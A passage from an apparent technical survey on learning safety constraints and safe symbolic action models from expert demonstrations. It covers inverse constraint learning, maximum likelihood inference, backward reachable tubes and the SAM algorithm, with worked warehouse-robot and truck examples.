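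They illustrate the gain on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, where the expert can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, and minimises distance. Before any demonstration there are $2^{25}$ candidate unsafe sets, about 34 million. Four demonstrations together visit 17 cells, which leaves 8 undetermined and $2^8 = 256$ candidates. Once the learner also uses the shorter trajectories that the expert didn't take, 3 candidates remain. They all mark the same six cells as unsafe and differ only over the other two, at least one of which must be unsafe. No task on this grid has a shorter trajectory that passes through just one of those two cells, so further demonstrations that minimise distance can't determine which candidate is correct.

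### How far into a hazard the proof reaches

Let $\Delta x$ be the greatest distance the robot can travel in one time step. Chou and colleagues proved that the learner can only prove a state unsafe if it lies inside the unsafe set and within $\Delta x$ of its boundary. To show that a state on a lower-cost trajectory is unsafe, the learner has to know that all the other states on that trajectory are safe. The previous state is therefore outside the unsafe set and at most $\Delta x$ away. If the learner works directly with continuous trajectories, $\Delta x$ shrinks to zero and the learner can prove only boundary states unsafe.

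If the warehouse robot moves half a metre per step and the stairwell is four metres wide, the learner can prove that at most a half-metre rim of the stairwell is unsafe. A complete rim would keep the robot out, since the robot can't cross it in one step. But the theorem only gives an upper limit, and the rim may have gaps, depending on the cost function. When the cost is distance, a straight stretch of the demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it gives no evidence about the floor beside it. The evidence comes from places where the person turned to go round something. The learner can conclude that the straight line from bay A to bay B crosses a hazard, but it may not be able to tell which cells contain it.

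The learner can exceed the half-metre limit by treating a continuous recording as a coarse list of points. It can then mark states deep inside the hazard as forbidden, but it may also mark safe floor. Chou and colleagues bound the distance between this safe floor and the hazard by the robot's top speed multiplied by the duration of the replaced stretch of trajectory. At a top speed of one metre per second, replacing a ten-second stretch could lead the learner to forbid a cell ten metres from the hazard.

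Everything so far assumes that the expert is optimal. A person who keeps two metres away from the stairs for comfort could have cut the corner across good floor. Because that shortcut has a lower cost, the learner marks the good floor as unsafe. If the engineers know that the person's route costs at most a fraction $\delta$ more than the best permitted route, they can protect against this by counting only trajectories that cost less than $c(\xi^*)/(1+\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.2$, only trajectories shorter than 25 metres count, which still includes the 20-metre straight line. With $\delta = 0.5$, the threshold falls to 20 metres, so the straight line no longer counts and the detour provides no evidence of the stairwell.

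No route that scores better than the demonstrated one crosses the loading edge, so the edge appears in none of the conditions and the solver can label its cells safe or unsafe. If the edge occupies 20 cells, every explanation of the stairwell has about a million versions that differ only in the labels on those cells.

This learner can also never prove that the edge, or any other cell the demonstrations didn't visit, is safe. If a candidate fits the data, marking one more unvisited cell as unsafe gives another candidate that also fits. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) therefore describes each state as guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe, or unsure. On a grid, only visited cells can be guaranteed safe.

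Engineers can get more definite answers by specifying the shape of the unsafe set. If it is an upright rectangle, for example, and two points are certainly unsafe, then the whole rectangle with those points at opposite corners must also be unsafe. The learner can also prove unvisited floor safe when no rectangle that fits the data covers it. But a wrong assumption can produce a false certificate. Suppose the engineers assume a single rectangle because they know only about the stairwell, and the demonstrated detour runs between the stairwell and the loading edge. No rectangle can cover both hazards without covering part of the detour, so the learner certifies the edge as safe.

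### Ranking the candidates by likelihood

Instead of asking what the data prove, a learner can ask which constraints make the data most probable. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an expert who usually prefers better trajectories but sometimes takes worse ones. When every action has a certain outcome, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is

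$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

if $\xi$ breaks no constraint, and zero otherwise. The parameter $\beta$ sets how consistently the expert picks the best route, and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Forbidding a trajectory that the expert never took removes a term from $Z$ and so raises the probability of everything the expert did. The most likely constraint therefore rules out the largest share of expected but absent behaviour without ruling out any demonstration. This means the learner can't forbid any state the expert ever crossed, even if crossing it was a mistake and the expert was lucky.

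Taken literally, this principle forbids every action the expert never took, because forbidding one raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. Scobee and Sastry avoided this by adding one simple constraint at a time, always the one that ruled out the most remaining probability, and stopping when the improvement fell below a threshold. They proved that the constraints chosen this way rule out at least about 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of the same size.

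A small calculation shows what the threshold does in the warehouse. Suppose the reward is minus one per metre, $\beta = 0.1$, and there are only three routes between the bays: 20 metres over the stairwell, 30 metres round it, and 60 metres past the far wall and over the loading edge. Without constraints, their probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Every demonstration takes the 30-metre route. Forbidding the stairwell raises the probability of that route from 0.27 to 0.95, and forbidding the loading edge as well raises it to 1.

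Scobee and Sastry measure the improvement by the fall in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the observed one. Here the fall equals the rise in the log probability of the 30-metre route, which is 1.28 for forbidding the stairwell and 0.05 for forbidding the loading edge. With a threshold of 0.1, the value they used in their examples, the learner forbids the stairwell and stops. More recordings of the same route don't change the result, because the divergence depends on the proportions of the different trajectories, not their number.

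Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would make the algorithm mark the edge as forbidden, but it would also mark harmless places that the person had about as little reason to visit, which is the error the threshold is meant to prevent. In Scobee and Sastry's grid example, the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm missed this ban because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed.

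The probability formula is exact only if each action has one possible outcome, which is not the case on slippery floors or with unreliable brakes. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to uncertain outcomes, with an algorithm that also estimates how much risk the expert tolerates.

### A game over several tasks

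The methods above are meant to find the hazard. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) aimed instead for a policy as safe as the expert's, which is easier to guarantee. They describe learning as a game between a planner and an opponent who chooses constraints.

The engineers first supply a class of possible constraints, each of which assigns a cost to every action in every state. In each round, the planner finds the policy with the most reward whose constraint cost is no higher than the expert's. The opponent then picks the constraint under which the cost of the planner's policies so far most exceeds the expert's. For instance, if the planner cuts across a stairwell that the expert avoids, the opponent picks a constraint that penalises the stairwell, and the planner has to find another way in the next round.

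Let $J(\pi, r)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J(\pi, c^*)$ its expected total cost under the true constraint $c^*$. The expert's policy is $\pi_E$. Kim and colleagues proved that at least one of the constraints from the game yields a policy with

$$J(\pi, c^*) - J(\pi_E, c^*) \le \bar\varepsilon\, T \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi, r) \ge J(\pi_E, r)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the opponent's average regret, meaning how much worse its choices were than the best single constraint in hindsight. This regret shrinks towards zero over the rounds. The reward half of the result holds because the expert always meets a limit set at the expert's own level, so the planner never has to settle for less. The safety half holds because the true constraint is one of the opponent's options. If the planner's policies kept breaking it more than the expert does,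 the opponent could do well by choosing it.

This guarantee holds even if the expert isn't optimal, so it is much less fragile than the proof that assumes optimality. But it covers only the demonstrated task, and the true constraint must be in the class the engineers supplied. The learned constraint can also pass the test while being wrong, for example by permitting the loading edge.

The planner in this game solves a constrained problem instead of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, proved that a fixed penalty can't always replace a constraint. For example, if the robot may use a busy but shorter aisle on at most half its trips, the best permitted behaviour is to use it on exactly half. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal must make the two routes equally good, so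 using the busy aisle every time is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule. Lindner and colleagues also showed that when two tasks share a constraint, there may be no single penalty that explains both experts' behaviour. Kim and colleagues avoid this second problem by weighting the shared constraint differently for each task.

They extended the game to several tasks because a single task gives the opponent too much freedom. Many planning algorithms deliberately randomise, so the planner occasionally visits every reachable state. The opponent can then distinguish the planner from the expert by forbidding everything the expert didn't do, but the resulting constraint is useless for any other delivery. With several tasks in the same building, the opponent must choose one constraint for all of them. An aisle that the expert ignores on the way to bay B may be the normal way to bay C, so the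 opponent can't forbid it without penalising the expert.

Kim and colleagues also asked when demonstrations identify the constraint completely. A constraint assigns one number to each pair of a state and an action, so the demonstrations need to come from as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are pairs. The constraint must make each expert give up reward, and no expert's policy may be a mixture of the others. A warehouse with 600 floor cells and four directions of travel has 2,400 pairs, so it would need 2,400 such experts.

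The condition also requires each expert policy to lie in the interior of the set of possible behaviours, which means that it takes every available action at least occasionally, including the forbidden ones. A person who never drives into the stairwell doesn't meet this requirement. The result therefore suits limits that allow some risky behaviour, such as a maximum average time spent near people.

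Kim and colleagues consider complete identification too ambitious, so they give a statistical guarantee instead. If the recorded tasks are a large enough random sample of the tasks the robot will face, the learned policies are nearly as safe and as rewarding as the experts' on average over new tasks. The number of recorded tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Like the bounds for cloning, this guarantee applies to an average, so a fall with a penalty of 100 on one task in 1,000 adds only 0.1 to the average penalty.

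### Failure sets and points of no return

A robot heading for the stairs too fast to stop hasn't fallen yet, but its fall is already certain. Control engineers call the states in which the harm has happened the failure set. The backward reachable tube of that set also includes every state from which no way of steering guarantees that the robot will avoid failure forever, whatever disturbances such as wind or slippage occur. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint learning finds the tube.

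A robot is driving along an aisle that ends at the top of a staircase and is too narrow to turn in. If it moves at speed $v$ and brakes with deceleration $b$, it needs $v^2/2b$ to stop. At 2 metres per second, a heavy robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres, while a light one that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs half a metre. Both robots have the same failure set, but at that speed a position 1.5 metres from the top step is inside the heavy robot's tube and outside the light one's.

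Qadri and colleagues first proved that an expert who avoids the failure set and an expert who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies. A policy that never reaches the failure set never enters the tube, because failure is certain from there, and a policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set inside it. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which of the two the expert was trying to avoid.

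Their second proof shows that one round of the game can recover the tube. The planner starts without any constraint and randomises, so it visits every state with some probability. A classifier then compares how often the planner and the expert visit each state $s$. The best possible classifier assigns the score

$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{0}(s)}{\rho_{E}(s)}$$

where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_E$ are the visiting frequencies of the planner and the expert. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. The expert never enters the tube, so all of it gets an infinite score. If the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

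The proof depends heavily on that last assumption. The person who drives between bays A and B leaves most of the building unvisited, and the formula gives the whole unvisited part an infinite score. The classifier finds the set of states the expert never visits, which matches the tube only if the expert visits every state outside it. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice and suggest pooling demonstrations from many tasks. In their simulations with about 200 tasks, the learned sets resembled the computed tubes. The proof also treats a fall from inside the tube as inevitable, although the tube is defined for the worst possible disturbance. Under a milder disturbance, an expert might pass through part of the tube unharmed, and the learner would then mark that part as safe.

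For the robot that made the recordings, the tube is more useful than the failure set because it shows where the robot has to start braking. But the constraint transfers poorly to a robot with different dynamics. A constraint learned from the heavy robot makes the light one slow down 2 metres before the stairs when half a metre would be enough, and it may keep the light robot out of places it could have used safely.

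Qadri and colleagues conclude that transfer from a very agile robot to a clumsier one doesn't make the clumsier one too cautious. An agile robot's tube is hardly larger than the failure set, and a planner that knows the clumsier robot's dynamics can calculate how early to brake. This conclusion depends on the planner looking ahead with the right model. Engineers might instead use the light robot's constraint in a simple check that stops the heavy robot when its next state is forbidden. At 2 metres per second, the check intervenes half a metre from the stairs, too late to keep the heavy robot from going over.

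Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, learning a constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only the states that all of them avoid. This set of shared forbidden states should come close to the failure set, and a planner could combine it with the dynamics of any robot. It would still include every state that none of the robots had a reason to visit.

### What to do with undetermined states

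A planner must either enter an undetermined state or avoid it, so someone has to choose whether such states count as safe or unsafe by default. Suppose the warehouse opens two new bays in parts of the building that no demonstration visited. The direct route to the first crosses level floor, and the direct route to the second crosses the loading edge. If the default is "safe", the robot reaches the first bay but falls on the way to the second. If the default is "unsafe", it reaches neither. As with the two warehouses that produce identical recordings, no learner can get both bays right from the recordings alone.

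Scobee and Sastry's threshold in effect makes permission the default, because anything the algorithm hasn't forbidden when it stops remains permitted. Lindner and colleagues instead treat everything as unsafe unless the demonstrations show otherwise. The same idea leads to cautious action models in symbolic planning.

Lindner and colleagues summarise each demonstrated policy by its expected totals of certain features, such as metres driven or seconds spent near people, with later steps counting for less. They assume that each safety constraint sets an upper limit on a weighted sum of these totals, but the learner knows neither the weights nor the limits. The learner accepts any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated totals, a set called the convex hull of the demonstrations. If one safe driver spends 2 seconds per trip near people and another spends 4, a robot that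 imitates each on half its trips averages 3. Any limit on this time must be at least 4 seconds, since both drivers are safe, so the robot respects it. The same argument works for any number of features and constraints.

The learner doesn't need to know the experts' rewards, and the experts need only be safe, not optimal. Lindner and colleagues also proved that no larger set has the same guarantee, because for any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and constraints under which all the demonstrations are optimal and that policy is unsafe. Extending the guarantee beyond the hull therefore requires assumptions that the demonstrations don't provide.

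In the warehouse, if the features record how often the robot is in each cell and what it does there, the hull contains only behaviour with the same expected visits as some mixture of the recorded trips, so the robot can't enter either new bay. Kim and colleagues criticise the method for this, arguing that a learner confined to replaying old behaviour may do extremely badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues had a similar problem in a driving simulator, where their optimiser sometimes found no policy inside a small safe set. The car then used a default controller, which kept it still before the intersection.

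Standing still is a sensible default for a car already stationary at a junction or a robot in an empty aisle, but less so on a motorway or a railway crossing, where a stopped vehicle is a hazard. The guarantee therefore has to include a demonstrated or otherwise known safe way of refusing.

Coarser features allow more generalisation. If they record only distance, speed and time near people, a trip to a new bay can have the same totals as a mixture of old trips, and the learner accepts it. This is safe only if the true constraints depend on nothing else. A trip over the loading edge may have ordinary distance and speed, and if no feature records drops, the assumption behind the proof is false. The cautious default can then accept an unsafe trip, as the permissive one does, although the mathematics is unchanged.

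### Rare hazards and absent ones

More demonstrations do help with hazards that turn up by chance. Suppose a leaking pallet leaves oil in an aisle on 1 trip in 1,000. If the trips are independent, the probability that 500 demonstrations contain no such trip is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

A 95 per cent chance of recording at least one takes about 3,000 demonstrations, since the number $n$ must satisfy $0.999^n \le 0.05$.

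A real building has many rare hazards. If it has 100, each present on 1 trip in 1,000, a set of 500 demonstrations will miss about 61 of them on average, and a set of 3,000 will still miss about 5. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day will meet each hazard about once a day.

Even these figures are optimistic, because demonstrations are rarely independent. If the floor is slippery only when it rains and the person recorded all 3,000 trips in a dry month, the number of trips is a poor guide to the chance that any of them included a wet floor. Even when a hazard such as oil is recorded, the learner can learn to avoid it only if the oil appears in the recorded state and the person gives up some reward to avoid it, for example by taking a longer aisle. If the person instead drives through slowly without slipping, a constraint learner that ignores speed will conclude that oil is safe.

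The loading edge raises a different problem, since it is there on every trip and the person never goes near it. Avoidance can be evidence of danger, but its strength depends on how often the person would have gone there if it had been harmless. Call that probability $q$. If the edge were harmless, $n$ independent trips that all avoid it would have probability $(1-q)^n$. If it were forbidden, avoidance would be certain. The trips therefore favour "forbidden" over "harmless" by a factor of

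$$\frac{1}{(1-q)^n}$$

With $q = 0.001$, 3,000 trips give a factor of about 20. The calculation is the same as for the rare hazard, with the person's visits in place of the oil.

In the earlier example with three routes and $\beta = 0.1$, $q$ is about 0.05 once the stairwell is off limits. The driver would then take the 60-metre route instead of the 30-metre one about once in 20 trips, which a competent driver wouldn't do. With $\beta = 1$, which describes a driver who cares about every metre, $q$ falls to about $10^{-13}$, and a million trips change the odds by about one part in ten million. For the optimal expert that Chou and colleagues assume, $q$ is exactly zero and the factor is 1 for every $n$, so the data never change the learner's prior belief about the edge.

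This also means that better drivers provide less evidence about places off their route. A careless driver who wanders around the building would reveal which parts are harmless, though at some risk to the robot.

Demonstrating a different task can change $q$ in a way that repeating the same task can't. If a person delivering to a bay just beyond the loading edge drives a long way round instead of taking a much shorter route across the drop, that single trip shows that something on the shorter route is off limits. The multi-task methods rely on such recordings, but somebody has to think of having a person drive the trip before the robot gets the same delivery.

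## Proofs about learned action models in symbolic planning

A robot can stay off the loading edge without evidence that the edge is dangerous if its planner uses only actions that the recordings show to work. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, turned this idea into an algorithm and proved that, under stated assumptions, every plan made with it works the first time. Because of this restriction, the planner finds no plan for some tasks the robot could have done.

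### A truck, a package and three places

Their example has one truck, one package and three places, A, B and C. A state consists of two facts, the truck's location and the package's location, and the package can be at a place or on the truck. The true action model is short:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from X to Y | truck at X | truck at Y |
| Load at X | truck at X, package at X | package on truck |
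| Unload at X | truck at X, package on truck | package at X |

The learner has only demonstrations, not this table. Planning researchers call these demonstrations traces, and all of them come from plans that succeeded. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, that only actions change anything, and that the traces record every fact correctly.

### Models that fit the traces and still fail

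Earlier learners searched for a model that explains the traces. ARMS (2007) turns the traces into weighted conditions and searches for a compact model that satisfies those conditions well. LOCM (2013) infers how each kind of object changes from lists of action names and their objects. FAMA (2019) guarantees that no trace contradicts its model.

*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) shows why even that guarantee is too weak. A model with all the right effects and no preconditions predicts every recorded step correctly, so no trace contradicts it. But a planner that uses it may try to load the package at C while the truck is at A. The traces can't rule this out because they contain no failed actions.

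Some learners fix errors in their action model by trying a plan and correcting the model if the plan fails. Stern and Juba wanted a method for cases where even one failure is unacceptable, such as tiny medical robots inside a patient.

### The safe rules, trace by trace

Their algorithm, later named Safe Action Model learning or SAM, handles each action that appears in the traces as follows:

1. Start by treating every possible fact as a precondition, and assume the action has no effects.
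2. For each recorded execution, delete every precondition that was false just before the action.
3. Record as an effect every fact that was false before the action and true after it.

Actions that never appear in a trace stay out of the model. If $s$ is the state before an execution of action $a$ and $s'$ the state after it, the result is

$$\text{pre}(a) = \bigcap s, \qquad \text{eff}(a) = \bigcup\,(s' \setminus s)$$

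where the intersection and the union run over all recorded executions of $a$.

Suppose that in the first trace the truck starts at A and the package at B. The truck drives to B, loads the package, drives to C and unloads it. In the second trace both start at A, and the truck drives to B and then to C without the package. In the third, both start at A again, and the truck loads the package and drives to B. The learned preconditions change like this:

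| Action | After trace 1 | After trace 2 | After trace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A to B | truck at A, package at B | truck at A | truck at A |
| Drive B to C | truck at B, package on truck | truck at B | truck at B |
| Load at B | truck at B, package at B | unchanged | unchanged |
| Unload at C | truck at C, package on truck | unchanged | unchanged |
| Load at A | not in the model | not in the model | truck at A, package at A |

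After the first trace, the planner can do little more than repeat it. The second trace shows that driving doesn't depend on where the package is. After the third, the planner can deliver a package from A to C through B, although no trace contains that delivery. It still can't bring the truck back to A, because no trace shows the truck driving in that direction.

### Why every plan works

Every recorded execution of an action succeeded, so the action's true preconditions held each time and the algorithm never deleted them. The learned preconditions therefore include all the true ones, so any action the learned model permits in a state can be executed there.

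The outcome also has to match the prediction. Every effect in the learned model is real, because the change appears in the log. But the learner can miss a real effect. For example, unloading at C might also close a gate that was already closed before every recorded unloading. The log shows no change, so the learner misses the effect, but it does learn "gate closed" as a precondition. The planner will therefore unload at C only when the gate is already closed, so the missing effect doesn't change the outcome.

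The predicted state therefore equals the true state after the first action, so the same argument applies to the second action and to each later action in the plan.

Juba and colleagues also proved that no safe learner can permit more from the same traces. If a fact held before every recorded execution of an action, the traces would look the same whether or not that fact was a precondition, so a learner that drops it will be wrong if it is one.

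### Solvable problems that the planner refuses

A planning method is sound if every plan it returns works, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. SAM is sound however little data it has. With no traces, its model contains no actions, so the planner returns no faulty plans but can't solve any task that requires an action. More traces make the planner more likely to find a plan when one exists.

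To bound the number of traces, Stern and Juba assume that the traces and the future tasks come from the same distribution. The proof is essentially the counting argument that Foster and colleagues used for cloning, applied to sets of preconditions: each recorded solution that a set would block deletes the precondition that blocks it. To solve all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the solvable tasks, with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

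$$m \ge \frac{(2\ln d)\,|A|}{\epsilon}\left(|X| + \log_2\frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

traces, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|X|$ the number of state variables and $d$ the largest number of values a variable can take. If the truck can drive between any two of the three places, there are 12 actions, and with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$ the formula gives about 7,300 traces. With 20 places there are 420 actions, and it gives about 820,000.

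The number grows so fast because the learner treats "drive from A to B" and "drive from B to C" as unrelated. Juba and colleagues introduced a "lifted" version that learns one rule for driving from any place to any other. It replaces each object's name with its role in the action, so a drive from A to B provides evidence about every drive. The bound becomes

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(2K\ln 3 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

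where $K$ counts the ways of attaching a kind of fact to the roles in an action. Juba and colleagues give 324 traces for the truck example. Their count leaves out facts about which place the package is at, and including those raises $K$ from 6 to 8 and the number of traces to 412. It stays at 412 however many places there are.

If future tasks come from a different distribution than the recorded ones, the bound on refusals no longer holds. The soundness proof still holds because it doesn't depend on the distribution. Under the guarantees for cloning, by contrast, a change of distribution can lead to harmful actions.

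A refusal is also weak evidence that a task is impossible. Suppose 90 per cent of tasks are solvable, and the planner refuses 5 per cent of those and all of the unsolvable ones. Then about 31 per cent of its refusals are of solvable tasks.

### Twelve competition domains

Juba and colleagues tested the lifted version of SAM on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, parking cars and pointing satellites. A planner with the true action model produced the traces, and SAM received them one step at a time until its model was equivalent to the true one. It needed two traces in the parking domain and one in each of the others. FAMA also recovered every model but usually needed more steps. On the largest floor-painting problem, it used 52 steps and SAM used 16.

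These numbers are far below the theoretical bound, which has to cover the worst case. They also come from favourable conditions, with complete, error-free logs and only domains in which every role in an action goes to a different object. If the same crate fills two roles in an action and changes, the log doesn't show which role caused the change. An extended version of SAM handles such cases by permitting the action only where the ambiguity doesn't matter. The experimenters also had the true model to compare with the learned one, so they could stop as soon as the learned model was right. A warehouse operator doesn't have the true model and can't tell whether two traces were enough.

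### Fuel, weight and other quantities

Real preconditions often involve quantities. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extends SAM to numeric preconditions by assuming that each one is a linear inequality, such as "the load weighs at most 10 tonnes". Under this assumption, a truck that has driven safely with 2 tonnes and with 8 can also drive with 5. With several quantities, the learner accepts any combination of values within the convex hull of the recorded ones, as Lindner and colleagues did with whole policies. It learns numeric effects by linear regression.

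The extension keeps the soundness guarantee, but refusals may never become rare. Mordoch and colleagues show that this can happen even when the precondition is a single inequality relating two quantities, such as fuel and distance. If the recorded states lie on a circle when plotted, then however many there are, a straight line can separate any new point on the circle from all of them. That line could be the true limit, so a safe learner has to refuse the new point.

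Their experiments compared two versions of the safe learner with PlanMiner, which has no safety guarantee, on ten sets of planning problems. None of the safe learners' plans failed. PlanMiner's models led to failing plans on 100 per cent of the test problems in a sailing domain, 75 per cent in a farming domain and 36 per cent in a planetary rover domain. In the farming domain, its model lacked the condition that a farm must have at least one worker before a worker can leave.

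In a satellite domain, after 80 traces, the safe models allowed actions in only 13 per cent of the states where they would have worked. A planner can often still solve a problem under these limits, because it needs only one route to the goal. The safe learners solved more problems than PlanMiner in four domains, but PlanMiner mostly did better in the depot, rover and two truck-driving domains.

Computer arithmetic weakens the guarantee. If the predicted effect of each action can be off by $\epsilon$, the errors can add up to $\ell\epsilon$ over a plan of $\ell$ steps. The guarantee holds only if the recorded states stayed at least that far from the true limits. With an error of 0.01 per step and plans of up to 50 steps, the distance is 0.5. An expert who regularly ran the tank down to the permitted minimum would violate this condition. Even when the condition is met, the guarantee doesn't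 cover goals that require particular numeric values. The experiments also used a checker with a tolerance of 0.1, so "no failing plans" means that no plan failed by more than 0.1.

### Effects that depend on circumstances

Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, use the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. If no such patient appears in the traces, the original rules already keep the planner from giving one the medicine, because "not the rare blood type" held before every treatment and so remains a precondition.

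Combinations of conditions are harder to handle. Suppose the traces include patients over 70 and patients on blood thinners, but nobody who was both, and all of them took the medicine without trouble. The original rules delete both conditions and permit the treatment for a patient over 70 on blood thinners. If the combination causes the reaction, the model is unsafe. The new algorithm, Conditional-SAM, therefore keeps a list of combinations that might trigger each effect. It crosses a combination off when a trace shows that the combination was present and the effect did not follow. It restricts the action in states where a combination still on the list could make the outcome uncertain.

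With 50 yes-or-no facts, there are 4,900 possible pairs of conditions and about 157,000 triples. Mordoch and colleagues proved that the number of traces any safe learner needs grows exponentially with the size of the largest combination of conditions that can trigger an effect. Someone has to set that size in advance, and the guarantee no longer applies if the true trigger involves more conditions than that.

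In tests on six domains, planners using the learned models solved every problem in three domains, 25 per cent in a fourth, 16 per cent in a fifth and none in the sixth. In the fourth and fifth, the learned models accepted nearly every state that the true models did, but their preconditions were so complicated that the planners often ran out of time or memory.

### Wrong and missing readings

SAM only deletes preconditions, so one false reading can permanently remove a necessary one. Suppose the warehouse robot's log records whether the next cell has a floor. If the sensor briefly reports no floor while the robot drives across good floor, the log shows a successful drive onto a cell without a floor. SAM then deletes the floor precondition, and the planner can route the robot across the stairwell.

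More data makes it more likely that the recordings contain a sensor error. If a sensor misreads the floor once in 10,000 drives, the chance of at least one such error in 10,000 recorded drives is about 63 per cent. Juba and colleagues expect that the rules can be adapted to random errors if the error rate is known or is the same for every fact, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. If the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, and the outcomes of actions are themselves random, they argue that safe learning seems impossible. The learner couldn't distinguish a true precondition that the sensor sometimes misreads from a fact that merely tends to accompany success.

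A missing reading is harder to handle for effects than for preconditions, where the learner can simply keep the condition. If the log shows that a fact was false before the action but has no reading afterwards, the learner can't tell whether the action changed it. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) handles such gaps by tracking every action model that remains possible. One of its efficient versions covers an expert whose actions always succeed. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) also keeps every model consistent with the demonstrations, and shows that using them in the most pessimistic way gives the kind of safety that SAM aims for.

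Recent work handles worse data but aims for something weaker than safety. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet et al., 2026) presents a method that learns from sequences of images, some of them missing or uninformative. The method consistently recovered the relevant parts of the true model on six visual planning domains. That doesn't establish that every plan will work, because one missing precondition can make a plan fail.

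*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents a method that handles conditional effects and noisy observations together, and tests it on a robot arm. The learner chooses the actions about which its candidate models disagree most. This is an efficient way to learn, but the robot has to carry out actions whose results it can't yet predict.

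### What "safe" leaves out

In all these proofs, "safe" means that the plan runs and produces the predicted facts. A plan that is safe in this sense can still harm a patient, as the medicine example shows. If the traces contain no patient with the rare blood type, the planner does not treat one. Once they include such a patient having a reaction, Conditional-SAM can learn the reaction as an effect of the medicine. The planner may then give the medicine to the next such patient, because it can now predict the reaction.

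The planner therefore needs a separate rule that reactions are unacceptable. Mordoch and colleagues say the purpose of a safe action model is to let engineers impose ordinary safety rules during planning and rely on them to hold during execution.

The guarantee also depends on which facts the log contains. If the warehouse log records whether a cell has a floor, the planner avoids both the stairwell and the loading edge. It can still reach a new bay across level floor if its map shows the floor and no other leftover condition rules out the move.

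Without that fact, the result depends on how much the learner generalises. The original version of SAM treats each move between two particular cells as a separate action. No trace contains the move over the loading edge, so the planner never uses it. The lifted version learns a single rule for driving to a neighbouring cell, and the space beyond the edge may look like any other neighbouring cell. This generalisation is why a few hundred traces were enough, but it can also let the planner drive over the edge. The soundness theorem remains true, but it assumes that the recorded facts can express the real preconditions.

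The lifted version is also limited to facts about the objects that have a role in the action. In the truck example, the package has no role in driving, so the learner cannot detect whether driving depends on the truck's load. If a ramp is safe for an empty truck but collapses under a heavy crate, the learner can detect this only if engineers give the load a role in the driving action.

Some harm doesn't stop the plan. If the truck drops and breaks the package while unloading it at C, "package at C" is still true, as predicted. The delivery counts as a success unless the log records whether the package is intact.

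According to *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026), almost all symbolic learners assume that the observations reveal every relevant kind of fact. Engineers could try to meet this assumption by recording as much as possible, but each extra fact can become a needless restriction. The rover domain in the numeric experiments had 26 kinds of fact, and after 80 traces the safe learners still required a rover to carry soil-analysis equipment before transmitting rock data.

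## Experiments on inferred constraints and goals

To test a constraint learner, researchers give it demonstrations that obey a rule it hasn't been told, let a planner use the constraint the learner infers, and count how often the planner breaks the rule. This count combines failures from inferring the wrong constraint with failures from not following a correct one.

### Inventing better trips

In the proofs about constraints, a better route that the expert didn't take counts as evidence of a hazard. To find such routes, a learner needs either a model of how the robot moves or a chance to try them out, which could send the robot down the stairs. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids new trials with a method called ICSDICE, which searches a second set of recordings for behaviour that received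 more reward than the expert's. Someone still has to produce those recordings by running policies that may break the rule.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, removed this requirement with a method called Counterfactual KKT. The learner knows the reward, but not how the robot moves or what form the constraint takes. It proceeds as follows:

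1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and make 64 alternatives by adding random changes to the expert's actions.
3. Run the expert's actions and each alternative through the network from the same starting state.
4. Keep the alternatives that score higher than the expert's actions, and train a second network, the constraint, to give their states high danger values.

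The score of a 24-step stretch is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{23}\gamma^h r(x_h,u_h)+\gamma^{24}\hat V(x_{24})$$

where $r(x_h,u_h)$ is the reward for taking action $u_h$ in state $x_h$, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come after the stretch ends. Without the last term, a robot that sprints for 24 steps and then falls over would look better than the expert.

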